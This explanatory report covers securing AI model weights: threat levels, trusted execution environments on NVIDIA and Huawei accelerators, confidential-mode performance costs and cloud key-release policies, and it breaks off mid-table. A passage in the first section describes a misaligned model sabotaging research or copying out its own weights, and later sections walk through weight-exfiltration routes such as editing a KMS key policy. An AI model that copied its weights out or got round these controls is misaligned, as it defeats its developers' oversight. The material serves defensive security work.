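# Protecting AI model weights from capture and theft: what to place in a chip, in the network and in cloud software

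## What has to be protected, and which functions need a place?

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learns in training. Large language models, such as those behind chat assistants, have billions of weights or more. A model's architecture determines how the weights combine with a user's input to produce an answer. Anyone who has the weights and suitable software can run the model on any computers with enough memory and processing power. The weights are stored as ordinary files, and a copy works as well as the original. Because copying leaves the original in place, the owner may not notice a theft.

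Training such a model costs far more than running it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and an estimate of less than half a cent to process a thousand tokens (fragments of words) with a finished model. These are 2024 prices, but the imbalance does not depend on their exact size. Someone who steals the weights skips the data collection, the research and the training run. They then need only the model's architecture, which RAND thinks an attacker might infer from the structure of the weights, and the computing power to run the model.

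The owner's safeguards also stop applying once the weights are stolen. While a model runs on the owner's machines, the owner can block requests, watch for misuse and ban accounts. In *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, cybersecurity professor Justin Cappos told CBS News that people who hold a published model's weights can bypass its safeguards. Someone with stolen weights can do the same, and the owner cannot recall the copy.

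Few leaks or thefts of model weights are publicly known. RAND counts at least one leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time, citing press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, Alper's Reuters report on a US congressman's letters to five AI companies, also says that few cases of stolen weights have come to light. The small number of public cases is weak evidence of safety, since RAND's interviewees from national security said that most operations by well-resourced states never become public.

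Model weights are large and can be kept in a few places, which helps the defender. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts them with research know-how, which can leave a company in a conversation.

A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, has 1 terabyte (TB) of weights. This size is realistic. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the AI security firm Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, puts today's largest models between hundreds of billions and a few trillion parameters. One terabyte fits on a portable drive and takes about 13 minutes to transfer over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. If each accelerator (the chip, such as a GPU, that does the model's arithmetic) has 100 gigabytes of memory, the weights alone fill ten accelerators, and an attacker who reads the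 memory of one gets a tenth of the model.

### Theft, capture and unauthorised use

Theft means that someone unauthorised obtains a usable copy of the weights. Capture means that an attacker gains control of the machine that holds the model, either by breaking in remotely or by taking physical possession. An employee who copies the file from storage commits theft without capturing anything. The host is the server around the accelerator, including its processor, operating system, administrators and hypervisor (the software that divides one machine into several virtual ones). If the hardware keeps the decrypted weights out of the host's reach, an intruder can capture the host without stealing the weights, but can still switch the model off and perhaps put questions to it.

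Many attackers only want to use a model. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) describes a decoy that the security company Symantec set up to look like an unprotected AI service. The decoy received more than 127,000 requests, mostly scans, attempts to use stolen access keys and probes for configuration files. One group sent it complete instructions for an automated hacking campaign, expecting a real model to carry them out at its owner's expense. An owner can stop this abuse by closing the service or cancelling the access key.

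In distillation, a competitor trains its own model on another model's answers, as OpenAI and Anthropic accuse Chinese firms of doing, according to Alper. RAND lists distillation among the ways of attacking weights, but the competitor ends up with different weights. Encrypting and guarding the original file does not prevent this.

### Where the weights are encrypted and where they are not

When ordinary training ends, the weights are unencrypted in the owner's storage. The owner then encrypts them for use, a step that Pattern Labs and Anthropic call provisioning. They advise destroying the unencrypted copy afterwards, because it is an easier target than anything later in the process. A stricter arrangement would be to train the model in a protected environment, so that even the owner's staff never had direct access to the weights.

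Encryption can provide most of the protection for stored weights. If the cipher is strong and the key is kept elsewhere, the 1 TB file can sit in ordinary cloud storage, because anyone who copies it still needs the key to read it. But a strong key is typically only 256 bits, or 32 bytes, so a limit on large transfers won't stop an attacker who already has the encrypted file from taking the key.

Loading brings the encrypted weight file and its key together. In a well-protected system, this happens inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area designed so that the host cannot read or change its memory. The TEE may be in the server's processor, the accelerator, or both. If the processor's TEE decrypts the weights first, it has to encrypt them again before sending them to the accelerator. In confidential mode, an accelerator isolates its memory and encrypts its traffic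 with the host. Without a TEE, the weights pass through the host's memory unencrypted, and an administrator with enough privileges can copy them.

Weights have to be unencrypted somewhere during computation, because the chip multiplies and adds their actual values. Homomorphic encryption, a technique for calculating on encrypted numbers, would remove that need, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged in 2025 that it could not yet handle AI models at the necessary scale and speed. So even a demanding design has a place where the weights are unencrypted. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft from a cross-industry task force, locates it in the accelerator's memory and compute cores. The draft calls for tamper protection there and for encryption on the connections between accelerators, which the ten accelerators in the example constantly use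 to exchange data.

A model in use usually also exists outside this path, as backups, training checkpoints, research copies and replicas in other data centres. RAND distinguishes five settings that need protection: training, research, internal use, a public service, and installation at another organisation. It lists "additional (less secure) copies" as an attack route and warns that strong security elsewhere does not make up for a less secure copy. Anyone who steals an unencrypted backup of the example model has all 1 TB of it, however well the accelerators are protected.

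### The functions to be placed

Common advice on protecting weights names measures: RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, for instance, recommends role-based access, storage on secure servers, and encryption both in storage and in transit. To build a system, one also has to settle which component does each job and who controls that component. There are eight jobs:

- Deciding on access: settling which people, programs and machines may use the weights, and for what.
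- Holding keys: storing the decryption key where an attacker cannot read it. A key management service (KMS) holds keys and uses or releases them only as its policy allows. A hardware security module (HSM) is a tamper-resistant device that performs cryptographic operations without revealing its keys.
- Decrypting: turning the stored file back into usable numbers, ideally only inside a TEE.
- Signing: marking a program as approved by means of a private key, so that others can recognise the approved version.
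- Verifying signatures: checking that mark before the program runs, and stopping the program if the check fails.
- Limiting outflow: capping how much data can leave a protected area in a given time (an egress limit).
- Logging: recording who asked for a key, which code ran and how much data left, in a place where the attacker cannot erase the record.
- Revoking: withdrawing a person's permission, a machine's access to a key or the approval of a program. Revocation affects future use only, and does not reach a copy that has already left.

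In key release, a KMS gives a machine a decryption key after checking its attestation report. The report is a statement, signed with a key in the hardware, that identifies the hardware and lists the measurements the hardware recorded. A measurement is a cryptographic hash of the software loaded into a machine or TEE, a short fingerprint that changes if the software changes. The check shows that the machine runs the expected program, but not whether that program is harmless, which someone has to examine beforehand.

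For most of these jobs, one component decides what to allow and another enforces the decision, and an attacker needs to defeat only one of them. If the owner's rule allows only two employees to read the weights, but an administrator of the host can read its memory directly, enforcement has failed even though the rule was sound. If an attacker gets a malicious program through the approval process, a chip that checks every signature correctly will still run the program, because its signature is valid. Moving signature checks from software into a chip therefore strengthens enforcement but does not strengthen the approval process.

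### Three positions

A function can sit in a chip, in a network component or in cloud software. The chips include the accelerator, the server's processor with its TEE, and dedicated security chips such as those inside an HSM. Network components, such as firewalls, encryption devices and gateways that meter traffic, sit on the connections between machines or at the edge of a protected area. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes a design with data diodes, which let data pass in only one direction. Cloud software includes the systems that build and release programs, the tools that start and stop machines, the KMS, and the service that manages users' identities and permissions.

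| Function | Chip | Network component | Cloud software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding on access | Fixed rules only, such as "run no unsigned code" | Rules about connections and addresses | The usual place: user permissions and key policies |
| Holding keys | Key store inside the accelerator, or an HSM | Keys for its own encrypted links | KMS, often with an HSM behind it |
| Decrypting | Inside a TEE, out of the host's reach | Link encryption only; the weights can stay encrypted underneath | Possible, but outside a TEE the host can read the result |
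| Signing | Attestation reports; code signatures, if the signing key is in an HSM | Rarely | Build and release services that call on a signing key |
| Verifying signatures | At start-up and when code loads | On its own firmware, or on files at a transfer gateway | Before a program goes into service |
| Limiting outflow | Can encrypt what leaves the chip, but sees no other route | The usual place: rate caps and one-way links | Quotas on accounts and on model outputs |
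| Logging | Measurements of loaded software | Connections and traffic volumes | Key requests and administrators' actions |
| Revoking | Rejection of outdated firmware, where the design allows it | Cutting a connection | Withdrawing permissions and disabling keys |

The chip, the network and cloud software each leave gaps in protection. A chip has no record of who left the company yesterday. Cloud software cannot by itself hide memory from the administrator of the machine it runs on. A network component can count the bytes in an encrypted stream but not read them, so it can detect a terabyte leaving but not a 32-byte key. Thiergart and colleagues therefore combine accelerators that isolate their own memory, a physical bandwidth limit around the machines that hold the weights, and a signing process for every program that runs on those machines.

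Each position also requires trusting different people. A chip depends on its manufacturer and on everyone who handled it before installation. A network limit depends on whoever configures the device, and it works only if data can't leave by another cable, a radio link or an open door. Cloud software depends on the provider, the owner's administrators and every account that can change a policy.

A protection's trusted computing base is the full set of parts that must behave correctly for the protection to hold. For a model running in confidential mode, it typically includes the accelerator and its firmware, any TEE on the processor, the program inside that TEE and the KMS that releases the key. The host's operating system is meant to fall outside it. Each check relies on an earlier one, and the first relies on a root of trust, a component (usually a key and fixed code in a chip) whose correctness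 everyone assumes. If an attacker extracts the key from that chip, forged attestation reports can look the same as genuine ones.

### Attackers and security levels

How much of this protection a model needs depends on who might attack it. RAND sorted attacks into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and defined five matching security levels, SL1 to SL5. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduce the classes and rename the levels WSL1 to WSL5, with W for weights.

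| Class | Comparable to | Time and budget for the operation | Starting position | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateurs | One person with limited expertise | Several days, up to $1,000 | No access, no infrastructure | SL1 |
| OC2, professional opportunists | One broadly capable person | Several weeks, up to $10,000 | Own attack tools, no access | SL2 |
| OC3, crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or an employee with far fewer resources | Several months, up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, or an insider's access | SL3 |
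| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber institutions | 100 people from several professions | A year, up to $10 million | State resources, such as legal cover and intercepted communications | SL4 |
| OC5, top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years, up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | SL5 |

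A system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" thwart most or all operations in the matching class, OC1 to OC4. For SL5, RAND says only that a system could plausibly be claimed to thwart most OC5 operations, and in 2024 it considered SL5 out of reach. Insiders are included only from OC3 up, so a company can fully meet SL2 and still lack an adequate defence against a disgruntled researcher. The top states can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers the few operations that matter most to them.

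The levels rest on expert judgement. RAND interviewed some thirty specialists, compiled 38 methods of attack and asked how feasible each was for each class of attacker. The specialists largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed widely about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The scale therefore gives people a good shared way to describe an adversary, but it is a much weaker guide to whether a particular design would hold at SL4 or SL5.

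RAND's classes describe human operations, and Thiergart and colleagues add the model itself as a threat. A misaligned model, meaning one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, might sabotage research or copy its own weights out. Their draft counts such models, along with models that an attacker has compromised, as a distinct form of insider threat. They expect defences against states to address much of this threat, and the draft does not yet contain measures specific to such models. Alper notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have reported break-ins by their AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools), though these were into other organisations' systems, which is different from removing weights. Defences against states also leave a gap, because a TEE keeps the host from looking in but does not stop the model inside from sending out outputs and tool calls. Access rules,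 code restrictions and limits on outflow have to control those.

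## What can a chip enforce that the host cannot undo?

The administrator of a server can replace its operating system, swap its drivers and read its ordinary memory, and can therefore remove any protection that exists only as software on that server. A chip can enforce some rules that the administrator cannot change, because they are part of its circuits or its firmware (built-in software), which the chip runs only if the manufacturer has signed it.

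NVIDIA's H100 is a working example. It belongs to the Hopper generation, which *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024) describes as the first GPU family with a TEE. NVIDIA publishes little about the inner workings, so *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the design from patents, driver code and intercepted messages. Some details below are inferences from that paper.

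### From a fused key to a signed report

During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a unique secret key into fuses in each H100, and nobody can change it afterwards. As far as Gu and colleagues could establish, only one security processor inside the GPU can read the key. NVIDIA also issues a certificate that ties the key to that GPU. Anyone who relies on the key is trusting that NVIDIA's designers left no other way to read it and that the factory kept no copy. Someone with a copy could imitate the GPU from an ordinary computer.

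When the GPU powers on, it first runs the boot ROM, which is code fixed in the chip. The boot ROM checks NVIDIA's signature on the first piece of firmware and starts it only if the signature is valid. That firmware then checks the next piece, and so on. This is verified boot, often called secure boot. On some boards, a separate controller made by Microchip also checks the first piece of firmware.

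The GPU loads part of its firmware from outside the chip at every start. The driver, the program through which the server operates the GPU, puts two firmware images in unprotected memory, where an attacker on the host can alter them. The GPU copies the images into its own memory and checks their signatures before running them, so an altered image doesn't run and the start-up stops. This check is reliable only if the boot ROM is free of errors and the people who hold NVIDIA's signing key are trustworthy.

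An old firmware version with a known flaw still carries a valid signature, so the GPU also records measurements of the firmware it loaded. It derives a second key, the attestation key, from its fused secret and these measurements, so different firmware results in a different key. The fused key signs a certificate for the attestation key, and the attestation key signs the attestation report. The report has 64 records, each with a hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. This scheme relies on the early firmware to correctly measure what comes after it.

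A verifier then checks the report. In the set-up that Gu and colleagues examined, the verifier is a program inside the processor's TEE. It goes through these steps:

1. It collects five certificates, which lead from the attestation key up to NVIDIA's root certificate. It uses its own stored copy of the root certificate, because a compromised driver could supply a false one.
2. It asks an NVIDIA service whether NVIDIA has revoked any of the certificates.
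3. It checks the signature on the report.
4. It downloads the expected hashes from another NVIDIA service, checks the signature on that list, and compares the hashes with those in the report. A single mismatch means that the GPU fails.

If everything matches, the user can switch the GPU to its ready state. A KMS can also require this match before it releases a decryption key.

NVIDIA designs the chip, signs the firmware, issues the certificates and publishes the values that the verifier checks the chip against. A mistake or break-in at NVIDIA could therefore pass every check. Pattern Labs and Anthropic hold the service provider responsible for guaranteeing that the root of trust's key has not leaked and that its measurements are correct. A cloud provider that buys NVIDIA's GPUs can pass on NVIDIA's assurance but can verify little of it, because most of the firmware is closed-source.

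### How the chip closes off its memory

Without confidential mode, an administrator of the host can read and change the GPU's memory and the control registers that hold its settings. The administrator does this over PCIe, the connection between the processor and the GPU. In confidential mode, a firewall in the GPU blocks the host from the protected part of the memory and from most registers.

Gu and colleagues tested the firewall as an attacker would, by reading the whole 16-megabyte address range through which the host reaches the registers, in about 4.2 million reads. Without confidential mode, 7.94% of the reads returned a value other than zero. With it, 99.78% returned zero and 1,042 reads, or 0.02%, returned another value. This is good evidence that the firewall works as NVIDIA describes. No one outside NVIDIA knows what those 1,042 fields do, and the researchers asked the company to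 explain why they have to stay readable.

The weights are unencrypted behind this firewall. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) points out that the GPU controls access to the protected memory but does not encrypt its contents, which is also why calculations run at nearly full speed. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes data in GPU memory as encrypted, but the study measured speed and did not examine the protection. Whether the memory is encrypted matters little against a malicious administrator but a great deal against someone who opens the chip package, an attack that NVIDIA's threat model excludes.

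Data moving between the two protected areas passes through a buffer that the host can see, so the sender encrypts or signs it first. The driver and the GPU agree on a shared secret at start-up and derive separate keys from it for each channel and direction. The GPU's copy units encrypt everything that goes from protected to unprotected memory. Once a computing unit has accessed protected memory, the hardware blocks it from all unprotected memory, so a program on the GPU can't write the weights there directly.

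Confidential mode also turns off tools that engineers normally use, even for the owner's own engineers. Asad and Grunseid found that detailed profiling does not work and that the usual timers give unreliable results. NVIDIA designed both restrictions deliberately, because such tools could reveal what is in the protected memory.

The host can still detach the GPU, reset it or cut its power, and neither the CPU's TEE nor the GPU's is meant to prevent this. The GPU's security processor can make a reset safe by deleting the keys and wiping the memory before the host can access it again.

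The channels between processor and GPU are weaker than the firewall. Gu and colleagues examined six of them. The channel for control commands encrypted the contents but not most of the metadata. An attacker on the host could follow which commands were in progress, and might reorder, repeat or drop some. On another channel, the duration of a transfer revealed something about its size. None of these weaknesses exposed weights. But the researchers could not assess the channel used by CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for GPU programs, because its software is closed-source. AI programs normally use CUDA to load their weights onto the GPU, so the main route for the weights has not been publicly checked.

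### Which parts see the weights unencrypted

An accelerator with a TEE still needs a server to send it data. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare designs that differ in how much of that server ever has the unencrypted weights.

| Design | Parts that see plaintext weights | What the rest of the host sees |
|---|---|---|
| Only the accelerator decrypts | The accelerator | Encrypted data, which it passes on |
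| Processor and accelerator each have a TEE | The processor's TEE and the accelerator | Encrypted data in a shared buffer |
| An unprotected accelerator is attached to the processor's TEE | The processor's TEE, the connection and the accelerator | Nothing, as long as the hardware or hypervisor keeps other programs away from the accelerator |

If only the accelerator can decrypt the weights, the key either never leaves the accelerator or comes from an outside key management service (KMS) that releases it only to an accelerator with a valid attestation report. Programs on the server then don't need a trusted execution environment (TEE), because they only forward encrypted weights that they can't read.

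With two TEEs, the processor's TEE re-encrypts the weights with a key it shares with the accelerator. This suits existing software, in which a program on the processor loads the model and prepares the work. But if one server loads the 1 TB example model onto all ten accelerators, an attacker who breaks into the processor's TEE during loading can collect all the weights, not just the tenth that a single accelerator holds.

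With older hardware, operators can attach an ordinary accelerator to the processor's TEE. The processor or the hypervisor can reserve the accelerator for the TEE, for example by letting only certain processor cores talk to it. Alternatively, the whole virtual machine can be treated as the TEE, which adds its operating system and services to the trusted computing base. In both cases the weights cross the connection to the accelerator unencrypted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call the approach "not airtight" and mention side-channel attacks, in which an attacker infers secrets from signs such as timing. The accelerator's debugging functions also have to be switched off by other means. This design can be a reasonable stopgap against an outsider who breaks in over the network, but hardly against someone with access to the machine.

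### Who controls isolation on Hopper and Blackwell

The H100 has its own TEE but needs a compatible server to use it. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (2025) lists the server requirements: a processor with AMD's SEV-SNP or Intel's TDX, and a hypervisor that supports it. SEV-SNP and TDX create a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor encrypts and shields from the host. The GPU's driver runs inside this virtual machine and negotiates the keys. An H100 used this way has the two-TEE design in the table above.

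The confidential virtual machine has all the privileges needed to configure the GPU, so an attacker inside it can undo the GPU's isolation, although the hypervisor and the administrators cannot. Gu and colleagues conclude that a compromise of the virtual machine effectively undermines the GPU's protection. They cite a dozen papers from 2022 to 2026 that describe flaws in SEV-SNP or TDX.

Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, extends confidential mode to groups of up to eight GPUs and encrypts NVLink, the fast connection between them. According to Thiergart and colleagues, Blackwell's memory isolation and code checks still depend on the processor's TEE, which their SL5 draft treats as a gap. Each additional trusted part gives an OC5 attacker another target, and the processor's TEE adds a second manufacturer, its firmware, and a complete operating system inside the virtual machine.

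The draft asks accelerators that hold the most sensitive weights to meet these requirements:

- The accelerator itself decides which of its memory the host can reach. The host cannot override this, even with full privileges.
- The accelerator removes the host's access before it decrypts incoming data, and finishes encrypting the results before it restores access.
- Keys stay in a dedicated secure element that the host cannot read, together with an identity key from the factory.
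- The accelerator checks a signature on all code before running it. This includes the small programs for single operations, such as multiplying two matrices, as well as the firmware.
- The accelerator also has the encrypted connections and the tamper protection described in the first section. If it detects tampering, it may erase its data.

Blackwell already has a fused key and encrypted NVLink. The requirement to check individual operations goes well beyond these features, and signatures alone do not satisfy it. A malicious host could leak the weights by running signed, individually harmless operations in a particular order. For instance, it could use an approved copy operation to move part of the weights into the area for results. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack and write that current accelerators have no mechanism against it. They see two possible defenses. One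 is firmware that accepts only an approved sequence of operations. The other is to merge many operations into one larger program and verify beforehand that it can't leak data. The second needs no help from chip makers but means more work for the model's owner.

### Ascend-CC: taking the processor out of the trusted base

*Ascend-CC* (Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, 2024) shows with a research prototype that an accelerator can do without the processor's TEE. The researchers, from Huawei's research centre in Zurich and ETH Zurich, changed the firmware of Huawei's Ascend 910A, a type of accelerator called a neural processing unit (NPU). Their design treats everything on the server as untrusted, including the processor, the operating system and the driver.

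A model runs in the following steps:

1. The model's owner and the user each agree on a secret key with the NPU. The NPU derives its part from a fused key and from the measurement of its firmware, so both can tell whether they are dealing with a genuine device and an approved version.
2. The owner encrypts the weights and the programs for the individual operations. The owner also computes a code over the programs in their correct order, which only someone with the key can produce.
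3. The host copies the encrypted model and the user's encrypted input into the NPU's memory, and queues the tasks.
4. When the host gives the command to run the model, the NPU first removes the host's access to that memory. If this fails, the NPU stops.
5. The NPU checks that the queued tasks point to the right programs in the right order. Only then does it decrypt the weights and the input.
6. The NPU runs the model, encrypts the result with the user's key, and then lets the host read that part of the memory.

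Much of the protection comes from the order of the steps, because the host can access the data only while it is encrypted. The check in step 5, called task attestation, addresses the composition attack. If the host inserts an extra copy operation, the sequence changes and the NPU does not run the altered sequence. The firmware also blocks commands for debugging and inspecting memory.

Large models barely slowed down. Several versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3, with 7 to 13 billion parameters, generally took less than 0.1% longer to answer. A small model with 125 million parameters slowed by 16% with a 50-token input, but by only 0.9% with about 2,000 tokens. Loading it took 50% to 71% longer, a delay that occurs once per session.

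Dhar and colleagues give an informal security analysis, without a formal proof or a report of outside attackers trying to break the system. They exclude side-channel attacks, and they tested one request at a time on a card with 32 gigabytes of memory. A model that needs ten accelerators would also require protected connections between them. The design removes the second manufacturer and the server's large, changeable software from the trusted computing base. That base still includes the NPU's control processor with its small Linux system, the task scheduler, the memory manager and Huawei's signing key.

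Two earlier designs also excluded the host, one using an accelerator from Graphcore and the other, ShEF, using reprogrammable chips. Dhar and colleagues consider both impractical for large models. The Graphcore design needed extensive hardware changes and did not allow interactive use of the model. Ascend-CC needed only new firmware and small changes to the driver software, and programs written in PyTorch, a common AI toolkit, needed no changes.

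In March 2026, Thiergart and colleagues still cited Ascend-CC as their example of an accelerator that controls its own isolation. They did not settle whether checking task sequences is feasible for training, fine-tuning and research into a model's inner workings. The doubt is serious because researchers often change what they run, and each change would need a newly approved sequence.

### What confidential mode costs in speed

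Owners will leave a protection off if it makes their models much slower. NVIDIA claims in a blog post that models in confidential mode reach "up to 98%" of normal performance. We can compare this claim with two studies from outside NVIDIA, one by Yin and Wang of Phala and one by Asad and Grunseid of Confidential.ai. Both companies work in confidential computing. All three results come from Blackwell GPUs with Intel's TDX. In the table, throughput is the number of tokens a system produces or processes per second.

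| Source | Hardware | Model and workload | Effect of confidential mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | B300 | Qwen3.5, 397 billion parameters, 4 to 256 simultaneous requests | Throughput down 1.0% to 7.5% |
| Yin and Wang | B300 | GPT-OSS, 120 billion, requests at a limited rate | Throughput down 1.1% |
| Yin and Wang | B300 | Qwen3.6, 27 billion | Throughput down 13.0% |
| Yin and Wang | B300 | Gemma 4, 26 billion, of which about 4 billion are active per token | Throughput down 27.6% |
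| Yin and Wang | B300 | Qwen2.5, 3 billion, reloading saved conversations from the server's memory | First token takes 131% longer |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | Qwen3, 8 billion, standard software | Throughput down 34% to 39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | Qwen2.5, 72 billion, adapted software, 1 to 32 simultaneous requests | Less than 1%, within measurement noise |
| Asad and Grunseid | Four B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion, adapted software | Throughput down about 1.5% |
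| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion, adapted software | Throughput down about 3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | Training two models of 41 and about 43 billion | 10% to 13% slower |

NVIDIA's figure is achievable but close to a best case. In its own table, only 2 of 14 settings reach 98% of normal throughput, and the average loss is about 4%. NVIDIA also used software adjusted for confidential mode. Asad and Grunseid got similar results with similar adjustments, but measured losses more than ten times as large without them.

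Small differences in the table mean little. Yin and Wang ran most tests only once, during limited access to the B300. Asad and Grunseid repeated their main measurements with MiniMax-M2.7 five times, but estimated the noise in a single run at about 2 percentage points. On this evidence, a 1% loss is indistinguishable from a 3% loss, but the gap between 2% and 35% is far too large to be noise.

The extra time goes on communication with the GPU, and small jobs need a lot of communication relative to the amount of calculation. The calculations themselves run at almost full speed. Yin and Wang timed large matrix multiplications on a B300 and found that they ran at 99.8% of normal speed.

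Asad and Grunseid show this for the commands that start work on the GPU. In confidential mode, each command crosses an encrypted channel and takes about 12 microseconds longer. vLLM, a common program for running language models, sends about 185 of these commands per step, which adds about 2.3 milliseconds. In each step, the model produces one more token for every request in the batch. In a test with a model of 9 billion parameters and small batches, a step took 4.5 milliseconds without confidential mode and 50% longer with it. Larger batches or models require more calculation per step, but the added time stays about the same, so the percentage slowdown shrinks. Asad and Grunseid expect it to be around 15% at the batch sizes common in production.

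Software can send fewer commands by recording a sequence of them and starting the whole sequence with one command. In an artificial test, this cut the slowdown from a factor of 2.41 to 1.04.

Data transfers slow down even more. The processor has to encrypt everything it sends, and Yin and Wang measured a drop in transfer speed from 55 to 11 gigabytes per second between the processor and one B300. The transfers also have to queue. Normally a GPU calculates while several copies run in the background. In confidential mode, sixteen parallel streams of small copies were no faster overall than one, and copies that should run in the background made the program wait. Programs that depend on this overlap slow down badly, which explains the 34% to 39% loss for the 8-billion-parameter model. In the busiest test, the GPU was in use 57% of the time instead of 74%.

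Changing the software also helps. Yin and Wang recovered 57% of the lost throughput in a test with the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model by turning off one scheduling option in vLLM. They also wrote a loader for confidential mode that loaded the 120-billion-parameter GPT-OSS model in 8.4 seconds, compared with 287 seconds for the standard loader. In the 1 TB example, each accelerator would need about 9 seconds to receive its 100 gigabytes at 11 gigabytes per second, compared with 2 seconds at normal speed. An owner who constantly switches between models will notice this delay, unlike one who loads a model once and runs it for days.

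Larger batches do not remove the overhead of encrypting traffic between GPUs. Asad and Grunseid found that encryption on NVLink reduces bandwidth by roughly 10% to 18% and makes short messages take about four times as long. Splitting a model over more GPUs than necessary therefore increases the overhead of confidential mode. Encryption also reduces training performance by 10% to 13%, because the GPUs constantly exchange intermediate results.

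For a large model with many users, a slowdown of a few percent is realistic, provided that someone adapts the software. The models most worth stealing tend to be of this kind, so speed is a weak reason to run them unprotected. It is a better reason in training, where a tenth of a leading model's computing budget is a lot of money.

Faster chips may also make the problem worse. With the same software and model, Yin and Wang measured a loss of about 10% on the slower RTX Pro 6000 and 26% on the B300, because the B300 calculates faster but its encrypted connection is no faster. A newer standard, TDISP, is meant to let a trusted device access the processor's protected memory directly. This would reduce the overhead of each transfer, but the processor's TEE would remain in the trusted computing base.

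### What a chip does badly

Thiergart and colleagues warn that hardware security features take years to develop, and that AI companies have to influence a chip before its architecture is fixed. Their task force wants AI companies to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, but lists as an open question whether suitable accelerators will exist in time. An owner who needs protection this year has to choose among features that chip designers settled on years ago.

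Some flaws in a chip cannot be patched. NVIDIA can correct much of the GPU's firmware, part of which comes with each new driver version, but it cannot rewrite the boot ROM or replace a fused key in chips it has sold. If an attacker finds an error in the boot ROM or extracts a key, NVIDIA can revoke the certificates of the affected GPUs, and verifiers will then reject them. This protects owners who check for revocation, but they can no longer trust those GPUs with their weights. If the flaw affects a whole model of GPU, an owner may have to choose between shutting down a data centre and accepting the risk. A backdoor added secretly to the hardware during manufacture would be worse, because it can bypass all the protections above it and might go unnoticed, in which case nobody would know to revoke the certificates.

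A chip also has no information about who is sending it commands, or why. It can check that a program has a valid signature and that a key is correct. If a thief uses an employee's account to start the approved program, the chip receives the same commands as it would from the employee. It also cannot detect that someone is sending a model thousands of questions to copy its abilities. Dhar and colleagues leave that attack out of their threat model and suggest that the owner build a query limit into the model's own operations. The NPU can then prevent the host from removing the limit, but the owner still has to decide how many questions to allow each user.

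## What must be trusted when cloud software releases the key?

A chip can prove which program it is running, but it cannot determine whether that program should have the weights. The key management service (KMS), which holds the key, usually makes this decision by applying a policy that people write and can change. Anyone who controls the KMS or its policy may therefore be able to decrypt the weights without attacking the chip.

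### Access rules and a cloud KMS alone

Suppose the owner of the 1 TB example model stores the encrypted file with the cloud provider Amazon Web Services (AWS) and keeps the key in AWS's KMS. The key's policy allows only the account that runs the model to request decryption, so a thief who copies only the file cannot read it.

The policy does not stop someone who can change it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of an attacker who has taken over an AWS administrator's account:

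1. The attacker searches the owner's storage and finds the encrypted weights.
2. The attacker finds out which KMS key protects them. This is not hard, because data that AWS KMS has encrypted carries a reference to the key, according to Trail of Bits' *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2026), a guide by a security consultancy.
3. The attacker edits the key's policy so that their own account may decrypt.
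4. The attacker asks the KMS to decrypt, and the KMS does so because the new policy allows it.

An attacker who can edit the key-release policy can give themselves access to the key without breaking the encryption or touching a server that runs the model. Requiring an attestation report in the policy doesn't prevent this, because the attacker can remove the requirement in the same edit. Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that everyone who can edit the policy can technically decrypt the weights, even if the policy itself is correct.

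More programs may also be able to decrypt than the key's policy seems to allow. According to AWS's documentation, if the owner doesn't write a policy, AWS KMS creates one that gives the owner's account full access to the key, including decryption. Administrators can then give individual users and programs in the account permission to use the key. Trail of Bits shows a policy that combines such a rule with a second one, which allows decryption from one approved TEE. Either rule is enough by itself, so any program in the account that has been given permission to decrypt with the key can do so without a TEE, though a reader could easily think that only the TEE can decrypt. The owner can fix this by naming one specific administrator in the first rule, or by adding a rule that explicitly refuses everyone else.

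### Key release, message by message

To receive the key, the caller must also be an approved program in a genuine TEE. Ortiz describes the messages that Trustee, an open-source key service, exchanges with the TEE. The host passes these messages on, so the program in the TEE should encrypt the connection so that the host cannot read or change them.

1. Request: The program in the TEE asks the KMS to start a session.
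2. Challenge: The KMS replies with a nonce, a random number that it uses only once.
3. Evidence: The program creates a temporary pair of keys and keeps the private key in the TEE's memory. The hardware signs an attestation report that covers the nonce and the temporary public key, and the program sends this report to the KMS.
4. Result: The KMS checks the report. If everything is in order, it replies with a signed token.
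5. Key request: The program presents the token and names the key it needs.
6. Return: The KMS encrypts ("wraps") that key so that only the temporary private key can open it, and sends it back.

The host can copy the last message but cannot use it, because the temporary private key never leaves the TEE. The reference design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic uses the same basic method, but without the separate token.

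Most of the security depends on the checks in step 4. In Trustee, according to Red Hat, users can supply their own policy for them. Several are the same checks that a verifier makes for an H100, and the table adds what an attacker could do without each one:

| What the KMS checks | What an attacker could do without the check |
|---|---|
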